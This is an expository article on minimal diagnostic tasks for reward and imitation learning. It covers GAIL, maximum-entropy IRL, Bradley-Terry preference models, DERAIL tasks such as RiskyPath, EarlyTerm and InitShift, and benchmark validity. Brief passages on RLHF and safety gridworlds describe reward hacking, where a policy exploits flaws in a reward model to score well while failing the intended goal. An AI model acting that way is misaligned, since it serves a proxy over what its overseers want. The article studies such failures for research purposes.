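# Minimal diagnostic tasks for reward learning

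## What reward learning is and what a diagnostic task is for

Reward learning refers to machine learning methods that infer what a person wants from data the person supplies, such as demonstrations, comparisons or ratings. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and a second algorithm then looks for behavior that maximizes the total reward. Engineers use reward learning when nobody can write the reward function by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a hand-written approximation often leads to behavior that earns the reward without satisfying the person who wrote it.

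Reward learning can go wrong in several ways between the person and the finished behavior, often at the same time. A minimal diagnostic task is a very small environment or test set whose score depends on one such failure and ideally nothing else. The task is useful to the extent that its score reflects the failure it is meant to measure and predicts how the same method behaves in a larger system.

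### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards how to act, usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

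Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes a world with two states. State A is hard ground, and state B is sand with food in it. In either state, the agent (the program that acts) can move or stay. Moving takes it to the other state with probability 0.8 from A and 0.6 from B. Staying succeeds with probability 0.9 in A and always succeeds in B. The only reward is +1 for each step on which the agent chooses to stay in B.

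A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state. The return is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, staying in B forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that starts in A and keeps moving until it reaches B has an expected return of V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 8.8. The policy "move in A, stay in B" is optimal.

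Now suppose the learner cannot see the +1. The +1 is then the true reward, which defines success, but the learner has only human data, such as a demonstrator walking from A to B and staying there. A learned reward of +1 for every step in B fits this behavior, and so does a penalty of −1 for every step in A with nothing in B. Both lead to the same optimal policy in the two-state world, so the difference is harmless there. It matters if the world has a third state C, because C is as good as B under the penalty but worse under the +1.

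### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

Behavioral cloning does not use a reward. It treats each state in the demonstrations as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label, and fits a policy by supervised learning. For a finite set of actions, the training loss is −ln π(a | s), which is large when the policy π gives a low probability to the action a that the demonstrator took in state s. The weakness, as Santana explains, is that the data cover only the states the demonstrator visited. For example, a driver who never leaves the lane provides no examples of how to get back into it. A small error can take the learner to an unfamiliar state, where further errors are more likely, so errors compound. A variant called DAgger reduces this problem by having the demonstrator label the states the learner reaches.

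Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behavior is optimal. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that this function ranks whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and so avoids the compounding errors of methods that fit one step at a time. They describe a common version in terms of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. The algorithm searches for a cost function that is low for the demonstrator and high for every other policy. Many of these algorithms need a lot of computation because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each cost function they try, to learn how an agent would behave under it.

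Ho and Ermon's own method, GAIL, trains a network called the discriminator to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. The policy earns reward for pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's. Training pushes the learner toward the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which describes how often each state-action pair is visited. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning also amounts to matching occupancy measures, so learning an explicit cost function first is unnecessary if the goal is only good behavior.

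*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because GAIL does not recover the reward function. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) likewise warn that the rewards GAIL learns might not correspond to a true reward. A GAIL policy can therefore score perfectly on a task even when the discriminator's output would be useless as a reward anywhere else, and a test of the learner's behavior alone cannot detect this.

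All of these methods need somebody who can perform the task. Often a person can only recognize good performance, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise contests. If σ¹ and σ² are two clips and r̂ is the learned reward, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

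$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Each sum is the total learned reward over the steps of one clip. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first clip's total minus the second's. In one clip from the two-state world, the agent stays in B for two steps and collects 2. In a second clip, it moves from A to B, stays once and collects 1. Here d is 1, so the model predicts that the person picks the first clip about 73% of the time. If d were 5, the prediction would be over 99%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts r̂ to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible.

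Under the plain formula, a person almost never errs when the difference in reward is large, but people make mistakes at some constant rate however easy the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Comparisons also determine only differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not affect the predicted choice between equally long clips, because both totals rise by the same amount. It can still change an agent's behavior a great deal where episodes vary in length, since an agent that receives positive reward on every step gains by prolonging the episode.

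Language model developers use the same formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a version in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. A neural network called a reward model gives each response a single score, the learned reward, and the difference between two scores predicts which response a person will prefer. A second stage trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, training may find responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the given reward while failing the goal it was meant to express.

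### Why a large benchmark hides the cause of a failure

Suppose a simulated robot trained to walk using human comparisons of clips falls over and gets a low score. Any of several faults could produce that same score. The teacher, the person who compares the clips, may have given too few answers or careless ones. The reward model may have learned to rely on something irrelevant in the picture. The policy may never have produced good walking, so the teacher never had a chance to prefer it. The learned reward may have been fine but the policy search failed, or somebody may have made a programming error.

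The benchmark results in *imitation* (2022), a software library that implements seven such algorithms, show this ambiguity. The algorithms reached the demonstrator's level on standard simulated robots, with a few exceptions. AIRL, an adversarial relative of GAIL designed to recover a usable reward, fell short on the Ant and Walker robots, and DAgger fell short on Hopper. *imitation* notes that the original AIRL experiments did not include Walker and the original DAgger experiments did not include Hopper, so the algorithms may perform poorly on those robots. That is a reasonable guess, but the benchmark cannot test it.

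High scores can also mislead, because in some benchmarks information about the reward can reach the learner through side channels, such as the moment an episode ends or a game score visible on the screen. A learner that exploits such a leak appears to have understood the human data. The *seals User Guide* by Gleave, Freire and colleagues (2020) documents a collection of test environments that includes "renovated" versions of popular robot benchmarks, changed mainly to close these leaks.

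Programmers face a similar problem with large programs and address it with unit tests. A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input whose correct output the programmer knows, whereas an end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) compares diagnostic tasks to unit tests, which are less realistic than end-to-end tests but are fast and reliable and isolate failures.

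The comparison holds only up to a point. A programmer can run one function of a program on its own, but a reward learning algorithm has to run whole even on the smallest task, including data collection, reward fitting and policy search. The designer therefore has to isolate a difficulty through the environment, by making everything else so easy that a working algorithm should handle it. One useful way to check whether this has worked is to run ordinary reinforcement learning on the same task with access to the true reward, as Freire and colleagues did. If that also fails, the fault may not lie in the reward learning.

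### From gridworlds to DERAIL

Small test worlds are as old as reinforcement learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) developed their use for safety questions with a set of environments, on grids of at most ten by ten cells, that illustrate eight safety problems, including side effects and reward gaming. Each environment has a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function that it does not. Where the two differ, the agent can earn full reward and still fail. In one environment, for example, the agent earns its reward by reaching a goal, but the performance function also subtracts points if the agent has pushed a box into a spot from which it cannot retrieve it.

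Leike and colleagues called such environments "minimal safety checks", arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves in a tiny world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. They noted that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists. They left reward learning out of the suite because it was harder to specify as a gridworld. They discussed it as a possible remedy, since an agent that had learned the performance function from people would no longer face a gap between that function and its reward function.

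DeepMind researchers gave the approach explicit design rules two years later. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, presented a collection of experiments known as bsuite, again with no reward learning in it, and listed five qualities that each experiment should have:

- targeted: performance corresponds to one key issue in reinforcement learning;
- simple: the experiment strips away confounding factors;
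- challenging: it pushes agents beyond their normal range;
- scalable: it shows how performance changes as the problem grows, instead of giving one score at one size;
- fast: results arrive within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

Their memory experiment shows what the fourth quality adds. The agent sees a single bit of information on the first step and has to reproduce it on the last, and the experimenters lengthen the gap from 1 step to 100. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, did well up to 30 steps and was close to random beyond that. Its training procedure passed learning signals back through exactly 30 steps. Varying the gap showed that the agent's limit matched a known setting in the algorithm, which is much stronger evidence about the cause than a pass or fail at one fixed length.

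Freire and colleagues brought the approach to reward learning in 2020 with DERAIL ("diagnostic environments for reward and imitation learning"), which they describe as, to their knowledge, the first such suite for algorithms that learn from human data. They proposed three requirements. *Isolation* means that each task tests a single dimension of interest, either a capability such as robustness to noise or the absence of a common flaw. *Parsimony* means that tasks are as simple as possible, so that many kinds of algorithm can run on them and researchers can repeat runs enough times to average out chance. *Coverage* means that the suite as a whole tests a broad range of capabilities.

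Some of these requirements are harder to satisfy than others. Anyone can verify parsimony by reading the specification of a task with three or four states. Isolation is harder to establish, because a second difficulty that nobody noticed could also cause an algorithm to fail. Coverage supports the largest claim. Freire and colleagues justify it by saying that it gives confidence that an algorithm passing every task will do well on general-purpose ones. Their experiments only use tasks from the suite, so this remains a prediction.

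### What a score can support

AI researchers have borrowed vocabulary from psychologists, who have long tested for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The central term is construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks this evidence into several kinds, and the DERAIL task NoisyObs can illustrate them. In NoisyObs, the agent has to reach the center of a small grid and stay there. It observes its two coordinates and 20 random numbers unrelated to the reward, and the task is meant to test robustness to such distractors.

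A test has content validity if it covers the full scope of the property it is meant to measure, not only a part that is easy to measure. NoisyObs tests robustness to pure noise, but not to a distractor that accompanies good outcomes during training, as length might with quality in a chatbot's answers. Passing it therefore supports a narrower claim than "robust to irrelevant features".

The score has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same property. To check this for NoisyObs, one could add useless sensor readings to a simulated robot, run the same algorithms on it, and see whether they rank in roughly the same order.

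Discriminant validity, by contrast, means that the score does not closely follow scores on tests of something else. DERAIL also contains an exploration task, Branching, where the agent must find one long path without a wrong turn. If the algorithms ranked in the same order on NoisyObs and Branching, both scores might only reflect how well each algorithm searches for a policy.

A diagnostic task has predictive validity if its score predicts behavior in another setting. The natural test for reward models is to measure the accuracy of several on a small set of comparisons, train a language model against each, and see whether the more accurate reward models lead to better responses.

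*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 language models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. One widely reported accuracy score for social bias agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, perhaps because a model that reasons badly about an ambiguous question gives the same wrong answer as a prejudiced one. Weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. The paper also did not control for general ability, which could make any two capability tests agree.

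Their most relevant result for small tasks concerns format. In their model of agreement between benchmarks, a shared scoring format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Diagnostic tasks tend to have small grids, few actions and short episodes, so two of them may agree only because they look alike. The classic remedy in psychology is to measure several properties, each by several methods. For reward learning, that would mean testing each failure in a grid, on a simulated robot and in text.

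Few benchmark designers go that far. Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences by keyword search, an automated screen and manual checks, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a language model benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of the definitions were of phenomena whose meaning researchers dispute. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, but weak evidence was enough to count, such as an argument that the tasks came from real use. Comparisons with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which are needed to assess convergent validity, appeared in 35.2%, and comparisons with a more realistic setting in 31.2%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who independently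 coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The last of those standards is easier to meet with small reward learning tasks than with the language model benchmarks the review covered. Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm from 15 random starting points per task and reported 95% confidence intervals. Few people could do this on a benchmark where a single run takes days.

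## Failures that can be derived on paper

Some DERAIL tasks are so small that a person can work out what a flawed algorithm will do before running it. Applying the algorithm's formulas to a handful of states gives a number, or at least the direction of an effect, that a run can confirm or contradict. RiskyPath, EarlyTerm and InitShift are best suited to this kind of calculation. Freire and colleagues built the first two around flaws earlier researchers had found in widely used methods, and the third around a gap in the demonstrations.

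### RiskyPath: treating luck as a choice

The agent in RiskyPath starts in state s0. One action leads safely to s1, where the agent can either wait or go on to the goal, s2. The other action leads to s2 or to a bad state, s3, with equal probability. Each step in s2 gives a reward of 1, and each step in s3 gives a reward of −100. The agent cannot leave s2 or s3.

With five states per episode, the safe route (s0, s1, s2, s2, s2) returns 3. A lucky gamble reaches the goal one step sooner and returns 4, but an unlucky one returns −400, so gambling returns −198 on average. These transitions are from the main text of the DERAIL paper. Its appendix lists s1 and s2 as the outcomes of the gamble, which would make s3 unreachable and gambling the best choice, so anyone rebuilding the task should follow the main text.

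The method under test is maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it because many rewards explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behavior optimal. They looked for a probability distribution over whole trajectories whose average state counts match the demonstrator's. Among all the distributions that match, they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. In a world without randomness, this makes the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its return. For worlds with random transitions they used an approximation:

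$$p(\tau) \propto e^{R(\tau)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The approximation assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behavior, and RiskyPath is designed to violate this assumption. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the problem by moving the transition probability into the exponent. A lucky gamble then counts as a trajectory with return 4 + ln(1/2), or about 3.31, which is more than the safe route's 3. In effect, an agent in this model can choose the lucky outcome by giving up 0.69 units of return. The unlucky outcome has its own, negligible weight, and the formula does not require it to occur as often as the lucky one.

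The table lists every possible sequence of states. The last two columns give each sequence's probability under the trajectory model, first with the true reward and then with the reward the model learns from a demonstrator who always takes the safe route.

| States | Return | Weight, true reward | Share, true reward | Share, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 s2 s2 s2 s2 (lucky gamble) | 4 | ½e⁴ = 27.3 | 47% | 39% |
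| s0 s1 s2 s2 s2 (safe route) | 3 | e³ = 20.1 | 34% | 35% |
| s0 s1 s1 s2 s2 (one delay) | 2 | e² = 7.4 | 13% | 16% |
| s0 s1 s1 s1 s2 (two delays) | 1 | e = 2.7 | 5% | 7% |
| s0 s1 s1 s1 s1 (never leaves s1) | 0 | 1 | 2% | 3% |
| s0 s3 s3 s3 s3 (unlucky gamble) | −400 | ½e⁻⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0 | 0% | 0% |

So even when the model has the true reward, it puts 47% of its probability on a gamble that loses 198 on average. The exact figure depends on two conventions, but none of the choices brings it near zero. Freire and colleagues state the model without the transition probabilities, which gives 64%. The table counts each state sequence once, although the agent has two equivalent actions in s2 and s3. Counting every action sequence separately would raise 47% to 69%.

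The calculation also predicts how often the model will gamble if the task changes. Making s3 ten times worse should change nothing, because the unlucky trajectory already has almost no weight. Raising the odds of success should increase gambling only gradually, from about 15% of the time when the gamble succeeds one time in ten to about 61% when it succeeds nine times in ten. With these rewards, gambling beats the safe route only when it succeeds more than 99.75% of the time. An experimenter could therefore distinguish this flaw from a general failure to learn by varying the penalty and the odds.

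### What happens when the model learns the reward

The demonstrator never gambles, so one might hope that demonstrations will correct the problem. The demonstrator visits s1 once, s2 three times and s3 never, and training adjusts each state's reward until the model's average visit counts match the demonstrator's.

The reward of s3 falls until unlucky gambles have no weight. Only the gap between the rewards of s2 and s1 then matters. Call this gap g, and let x = e^(−g). Each additional visit to s1 takes the place of a visit to s2 and multiplies a sequence's weight by x. The five remaining sequences have weights ½, x, x², x³ and x⁴, for zero to four visits to s1. Their average number of visits equals 1 when

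$$x^2 + 2x^3 + 3x^4 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The solution is x ≈ 0.448, which gives a gap of about 0.80. The lucky gamble has a share of 0.5/1.278, or 39%. Without the factor of ½ for the transition, its share would be 46%. The state counts match because lucky gambles skip s1 and delayed trajectories visit it too often, and these errors cancel. Training has converged, and a programmer who checked only the state counts would find nothing wrong.

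Two behaviors with the same average state-visit counts normally have the same average return, whatever the true reward is, because the return is a sum over state visits. This guarantee fails here because no policy can produce the model's distribution. A policy that got lucky 39% of the time would also get unlucky 39% of the time. An agent that follows the model's action probabilities in the real environment gambles 39% of the time, loses half of those gambles, and has an average return of about −76. A policy that acts at random averages about −98. On the scale that Freire and colleagues use, where random behavior scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the agent's predicted score is about 0.22.

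A run may not reproduce that number, because programs compute the counts differently. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithms only approximate the counts the model requires, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. The 2008 algorithm derives action probabilities from the optimistic model but then uses the real transitions to count state visits. On RiskyPath this should make the result worse. Some gambles now end in s3, so s2 gets too few visits. The update then raises the reward of s2, which makes the gamble even more attractive. If the program computes a separate policy for each step, this loop can settle only when the policy gambles every time, which would score about −1. Scores of 0.22 and about −1 would both be evidence of the same flaw in the model, but the difference would suggest that the programs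 compute the counts differently.

Snoswell and colleagues also defend the trajectory model. They prove that, of all the distributions with the right counts, it has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from the one the transition probabilities alone would produce. This justifies the 2008 formula better than the original approximation did. The proof does not help on RiskyPath, since the closest distribution can still be one that no agent could produce.

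### The causal version

Ziebart and two coauthors repaired the model two years later. The distribution over trajectories, they argued, treats the agent as if it knew future states when choosing earlier actions. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), they instead maximize causal entropy, which measures the uncertainty in each action given only what the agent has seen so far. The randomness of the coin does not count. The resulting model works backward from the end of the episode:

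$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = r(s) + \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of what follows action a, and the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). The trajectory model differs from the causal model in only one step. The causal model averages the values of the possible next states, while the trajectory model averages the exponentials of those values and then takes the logarithm.

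That one step determines the result in RiskyPath. Under the true reward, the safe action has a value of ln(e³ + e² + e + 1), or about 3.44, in both models. Under the causal model, the gamble's value is the average of 4 and −400, which is −198, so the probability of choosing it is about e^(−201). Under the trajectory model, its value is ln(½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴⁰⁰), or about 3.31, so the two actions are almost equally likely.

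With the causal model, lowering the reward of s3 does reduce the value of gambling, so training can match the demonstrator's behavior as closely as one likes. On RiskyPath, the causal version of an algorithm should therefore score close to 1, and a trajectory version that differs in only one line should score far below it. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two models agree when transitions are deterministic, so the experimenter can run a control by replacing the coin flip with a certain outcome. Any difference that remains must come from something else, such as a programming error.

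The same optimism appears in a neighboring field that treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) derives a value formula with the logarithm outside the average and warns that an agent using it may take extreme risks if there is any chance of a high reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. Both fix it by requiring the inferred distribution to keep the real transition probabilities, as the causal model does. The trajectory form still appears, for example in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

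RiskyPath detects algorithms that ignore the chance of a bad outcome. Despite its name, it cannot show whether an algorithm would recognize a risk-averse demonstrator, because its demonstrator maximizes average return. Methods that judge one state-action pair at a time should pass easily. In GAIL, for example, the discriminator can learn to penalize the risky action without modeling the transition probabilities, because that action never appears in the demonstrations.

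### EarlyTerm: when the sign of the reward decides

EarlyTerm targets a flaw in how programs handle the end of an episode. It has three states. The agent always moves from the first state to the second, where it can return to the first or move to the third, a terminal state that ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every state has a reward of +1, so the agent should keep alternating between the first two states. In EarlyTerm− every state has a reward of −1, so the agent should move to the terminal state as soon as it can.

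Consider GAIL, whose discriminator outputs D, the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. Programmers commonly turn D into a reward in one of two ways:

$$r_{+} = -\log(1 - D), \qquad r_{-} = \log D$$

Both rewards rise as D rises, so both are higher for pairs that resemble the demonstrator's. But D lies between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative. The first reward is therefore always positive and the second always negative, whatever the discriminator has learned.

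A reward that is always positive or always negative would be harmless if every episode had the same length. But many programs add no reward after an episode ends, which gives the terminal state a value of zero. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs ½ everywhere. The positive form then gives a reward of ln 2, or 0.69, per step. An agent that leaves at the first chance collects 1.39, and each additional trip around the loop adds 1.39. With the negative form, each trip subtracts 1.39, and leaving prevents further losses. The agent will therefore prolong the episode under the positive form and end it under the negative form, without using the demonstrations in either case.

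A trained discriminator does not necessarily solve this. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* works through a case with the same layout as EarlyTerm, in which the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes back to state 1 once before reaching the goal. The best possible discriminator for these two trajectories outputs ½ for the move from 1 to 2, ⅔ for the move to the goal, and 0 for the move back, which the demonstrator never makes. The positive form turns these into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the demonstrator's trajectory returns about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* shows that the direct route would have the higher return only if the reward for the first move were about 2% or less of the reward for the last one, and here it is 63%.

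The argument becomes simpler if the discriminator is perfect. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, assume a reward of R for the demonstrator's action and 0 for anything else. One step from the goal, finishing pays R. Turning back pays nothing now, but the agent can then repeat the demonstrator's previous move, turn back again, and so on, which is worth

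$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma^2} R$$

The return from looping forever is at least R, the return from finishing, whenever γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for any discount factor γ above about 0.618. With the usual γ of 0.99, looping forever returns almost 50 times as much as finishing.

The negative form has the opposite problem in EarlyTerm+, where the demonstrator never leaves. The learner receives a penalty of −ln D once for leaving. If it imitates well and D is ½ for everything the demonstrator does, staying brings a penalty of ln 2 on each of the n remaining steps. Ignoring discounting, leaving gives the smaller total penalty unless D for the exit is below 1/2ⁿ. With eight steps to go, the discriminator would have to assign a probability below 0.4% to the demonstrator having made that move, which might be achievable. With 100 steps to go, the probability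 would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰. EarlyTerm's ten-step limit therefore makes the test lenient, and an algorithm that passes could still be biased in longer episodes.

The positive form should do well on EarlyTerm+ and worse than random on EarlyTerm−, and the negative form should do the reverse. The two versions of the task are therefore most useful together, since either one alone would give one of these biased programs a perfect score. An algorithm passes only if it does well on both, which requires learning from the demonstrations whether to prolong the episode or end it.

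### Repairs for termination bias

The repair in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* keeps the reward formula and changes what happens after the end. The finished episode continues in an absorbing state, a state the agent can never leave, and the discriminator learns a reward for it like any other. If r_T is the reward for the last real step and r_abs is the learned reward of the absorbing state, the return from that step becomes

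$$r_T + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots = r_T + \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}$$

In code, the repair requires one additional input that equals 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere. Kostrikov and his coauthors let the algorithm learn the value of the absorbing state step by step, because using the formula on the right was much less stable in practice.

With the repair, the discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere gives the agent 0.69 per step forever whether it stays or leaves, so the agent no longer prefers either. Demonstrations can then create a preference. If the demonstrator ends episodes early and the learner does not, the absorbing state appears mostly in the demonstrator's data, and the discriminator gives it a high reward. On EarlyTerm, a repaired program should do well on both versions, and a repaired program with an uninformative discriminator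 should favor neither.

Jena and colleagues object that the repair uses one absorbing state for every kind of ending. One of their grid tasks has four doors. The agent should open the red one, but opening any door ends the episode. Every door leads to the same absorbing state, where with γ = 0.99 the discounted rewards add up to 99 times the reward for one step. If D is ½ in that state, they total about 69, while the choice of door affects a single step worth about 1. The right door still earns slightly more, but a learning algorithm with noisy estimates can easily miss the difference. EarlyTerm has only one terminal state, so it cannot expose this weakness.

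Their alternative is a reward that can have either sign:

$$r = \log D - \log(1 - D)$$

This reward is positive when D is above ½, negative when D is below ½, and zero when the discriminator cannot tell whether the action is the demonstrator's. With a perfect discriminator, the demonstrator's action gets R and any other action gets −R. An agent that repeatedly turns back one step from the goal gets −R + γR − γ²R + …, which equals −R/(1 + γ). This is negative for every discount factor, so finishing is always better. Ending the episode with a wrong action is also worse than taking the demonstrator's action, because the last step then gets −R instead of R.

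The weak point of this proof is its assumption of a perfect discriminator. AIRL already uses the same formula, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* describes what goes wrong with it early in training. An untrained agent behaves nothing like the demonstrator, so the discriminator correctly identifies most of its actions as the agent's. If D is 0.2 for everything the agent does, each step gives a reward of −1.39 and the agent learns to end episodes quickly. It may then never survive long enough to produce the behavior that would earn a positive reward. The formula replaces the fixed bias of the other two with one that depends on the stage of training.

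Fixed-length episodes avoid the issue. The documentation of *imitation* recommends them for all tests of reward learning, and by default the library blocks training of GAIL, AIRL and comparison-based methods on variable-length tasks. Besides causing bias, variable length leaks information about the reward, because designers usually choose the ending to mark success or failure. In common tasks such as balancing a pole, an algorithm can therefore succeed by learning "a single bit", the sign of the reward. According to the documentation, the absorbing-state repair only lets all algorithms exploit this leak equally. Fixed-length episodes make comparisons fairer, but they remove the difficulty only from the test. The program will still be biased if somebody later applies it to a task that really ends.

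### InitShift: when the demonstrations contain no answer

Unlike RiskyPath and EarlyTerm, which expose mistakes that a better algorithm can avoid, InitShift shows a limit that applies to every algorithm learning from the same demonstrations. The task is a tree with seven states. From the root, s0, the agent moves left to s1 or right to s2. From s1 it can reach the leaves s3 (reward +1) and s4 (−1), and from s2 the leaves s5 (−1) and s6 (+2). The demonstrator starts at the root and always goes right twice, to s6. The learner starts at s1, so it can reach only s3 or s4. *Diagnostic Tasks*, the documentation for the released seals software, lists the two starting points as separate environments, InitShiftTrain and InitShiftTest.

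Swapping the rewards of s3 and s4 shows why the demonstrations cannot help. The best leaf from the root is still s6, so the demonstrator behaves the same way in both trees and a learning algorithm receives the same data. If the algorithm learns to go left from s1 with probability q, its average reward is 2q − 1 in the original tree and 1 − 2q in the swapped one. These add up to zero, so any algorithm that does better than chance in one tree does worse than chance by the same amount in the other.

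Gleave and Toyer distinguish harmless ambiguities in a learned reward, such as its scale, from those that change the best behavior in states the demonstrator never visited. The two-state world, once it gained a third state, was a small example of the second kind.

The proof depends on a perfect demonstrator. If the demonstrator instead chose each leaf with probability proportional to exp(reward), as the maximum entropy model assumes, it would end up in s3 about 25% of the time and in s4 about 3%. Enough demonstrations would then show that s3 is better, so flawed demonstrations can be more informative in this respect than flawless ones.

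By this argument, an algorithm that favors no action should score 0 on average, the same as random behavior. Some algorithms should do worse, because the demonstrator only ever moves right. If the learned reward depends on the action as well as the state, and the network generalizes what it learned about "right" to s1, the agent goes right, reaches s4 and receives −1. With a reward that depends only on the state, there is no learned preference for "right" to generalize, so the agent should score closer to chance.

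The negative result depends on which leaf the designers made the good one. In the swapped tree, the same habit of going right would lead to the better leaf and earn a perfect score, so the result doesn't show that rewards based on actions are worse. EarlyTerm avoids this problem by including both signs, and InitShift would be more informative if it also included its mirror image. An algorithm's average over the two trees would then have to be zero, and any other result would mean that information had leaked.

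Comparisons solve the task easily. The learner tries both branches from s1, and a teacher says which trajectory was better. One answer is enough if the teacher is a program that compares true rewards. A teacher who errs as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would prefer s3 about 88% of the time, because the returns differ by 2, so the learner would need only a few repetitions.

The difference comes from where the data are collected. Comparisons between s5 and s6 would help the learner no more than the demonstrations do, but a single demonstration starting at s1 would be enough, as would the labels that DAgger collects. InitShift therefore measures whether the human data cover the states the learner will face. The comparison-based method in DERAIL has an advantage because it collects its data from the learner's own starting point. Gleave and Toyer add that this kind of active questioning requires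 more mental effort from the person.

### How often the derived failures matter

A derivation like these proves that the algorithm does the wrong thing in at least one environment, even when it is correctly programmed and has unlimited data. No later benchmark result can overturn that. The derivation doesn't show how often the failure occurs, which depends on how many real tasks share the feature the small task isolates.

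The best-known early application of the trajectory model lacked that feature. Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They represented the road network as a deterministic world with more than 300,000 states, in which a driver who chooses a turn always completes it. The method's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.7% for the best alternative. The causal model makes the same predictions in a deterministic world, so this result is not evidence about how the method handles risk. The flaw could still matter in later methods based on this one. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning, which extended the method to simulated robots, is sound only for deterministic worlds, and that many of the key results behind AIRL also hold only in such worlds.

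The experimental evidence on termination bias at first appears to contradict the derivation. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight ways of turning D into a reward on six simulated robot tasks. The always-positive reward, which is unsuitable for tasks with a goal according to the derivation, reached between 91% and 110% of the demonstrator's score on all six. The reward that can take either sign, which was supposed to be unbiased, scored close to zero on the Ant, Hopper and Walker robots and about a third of the demonstrator's score on a fourth, BipedalWalker. Wang saw a conflict between these results and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

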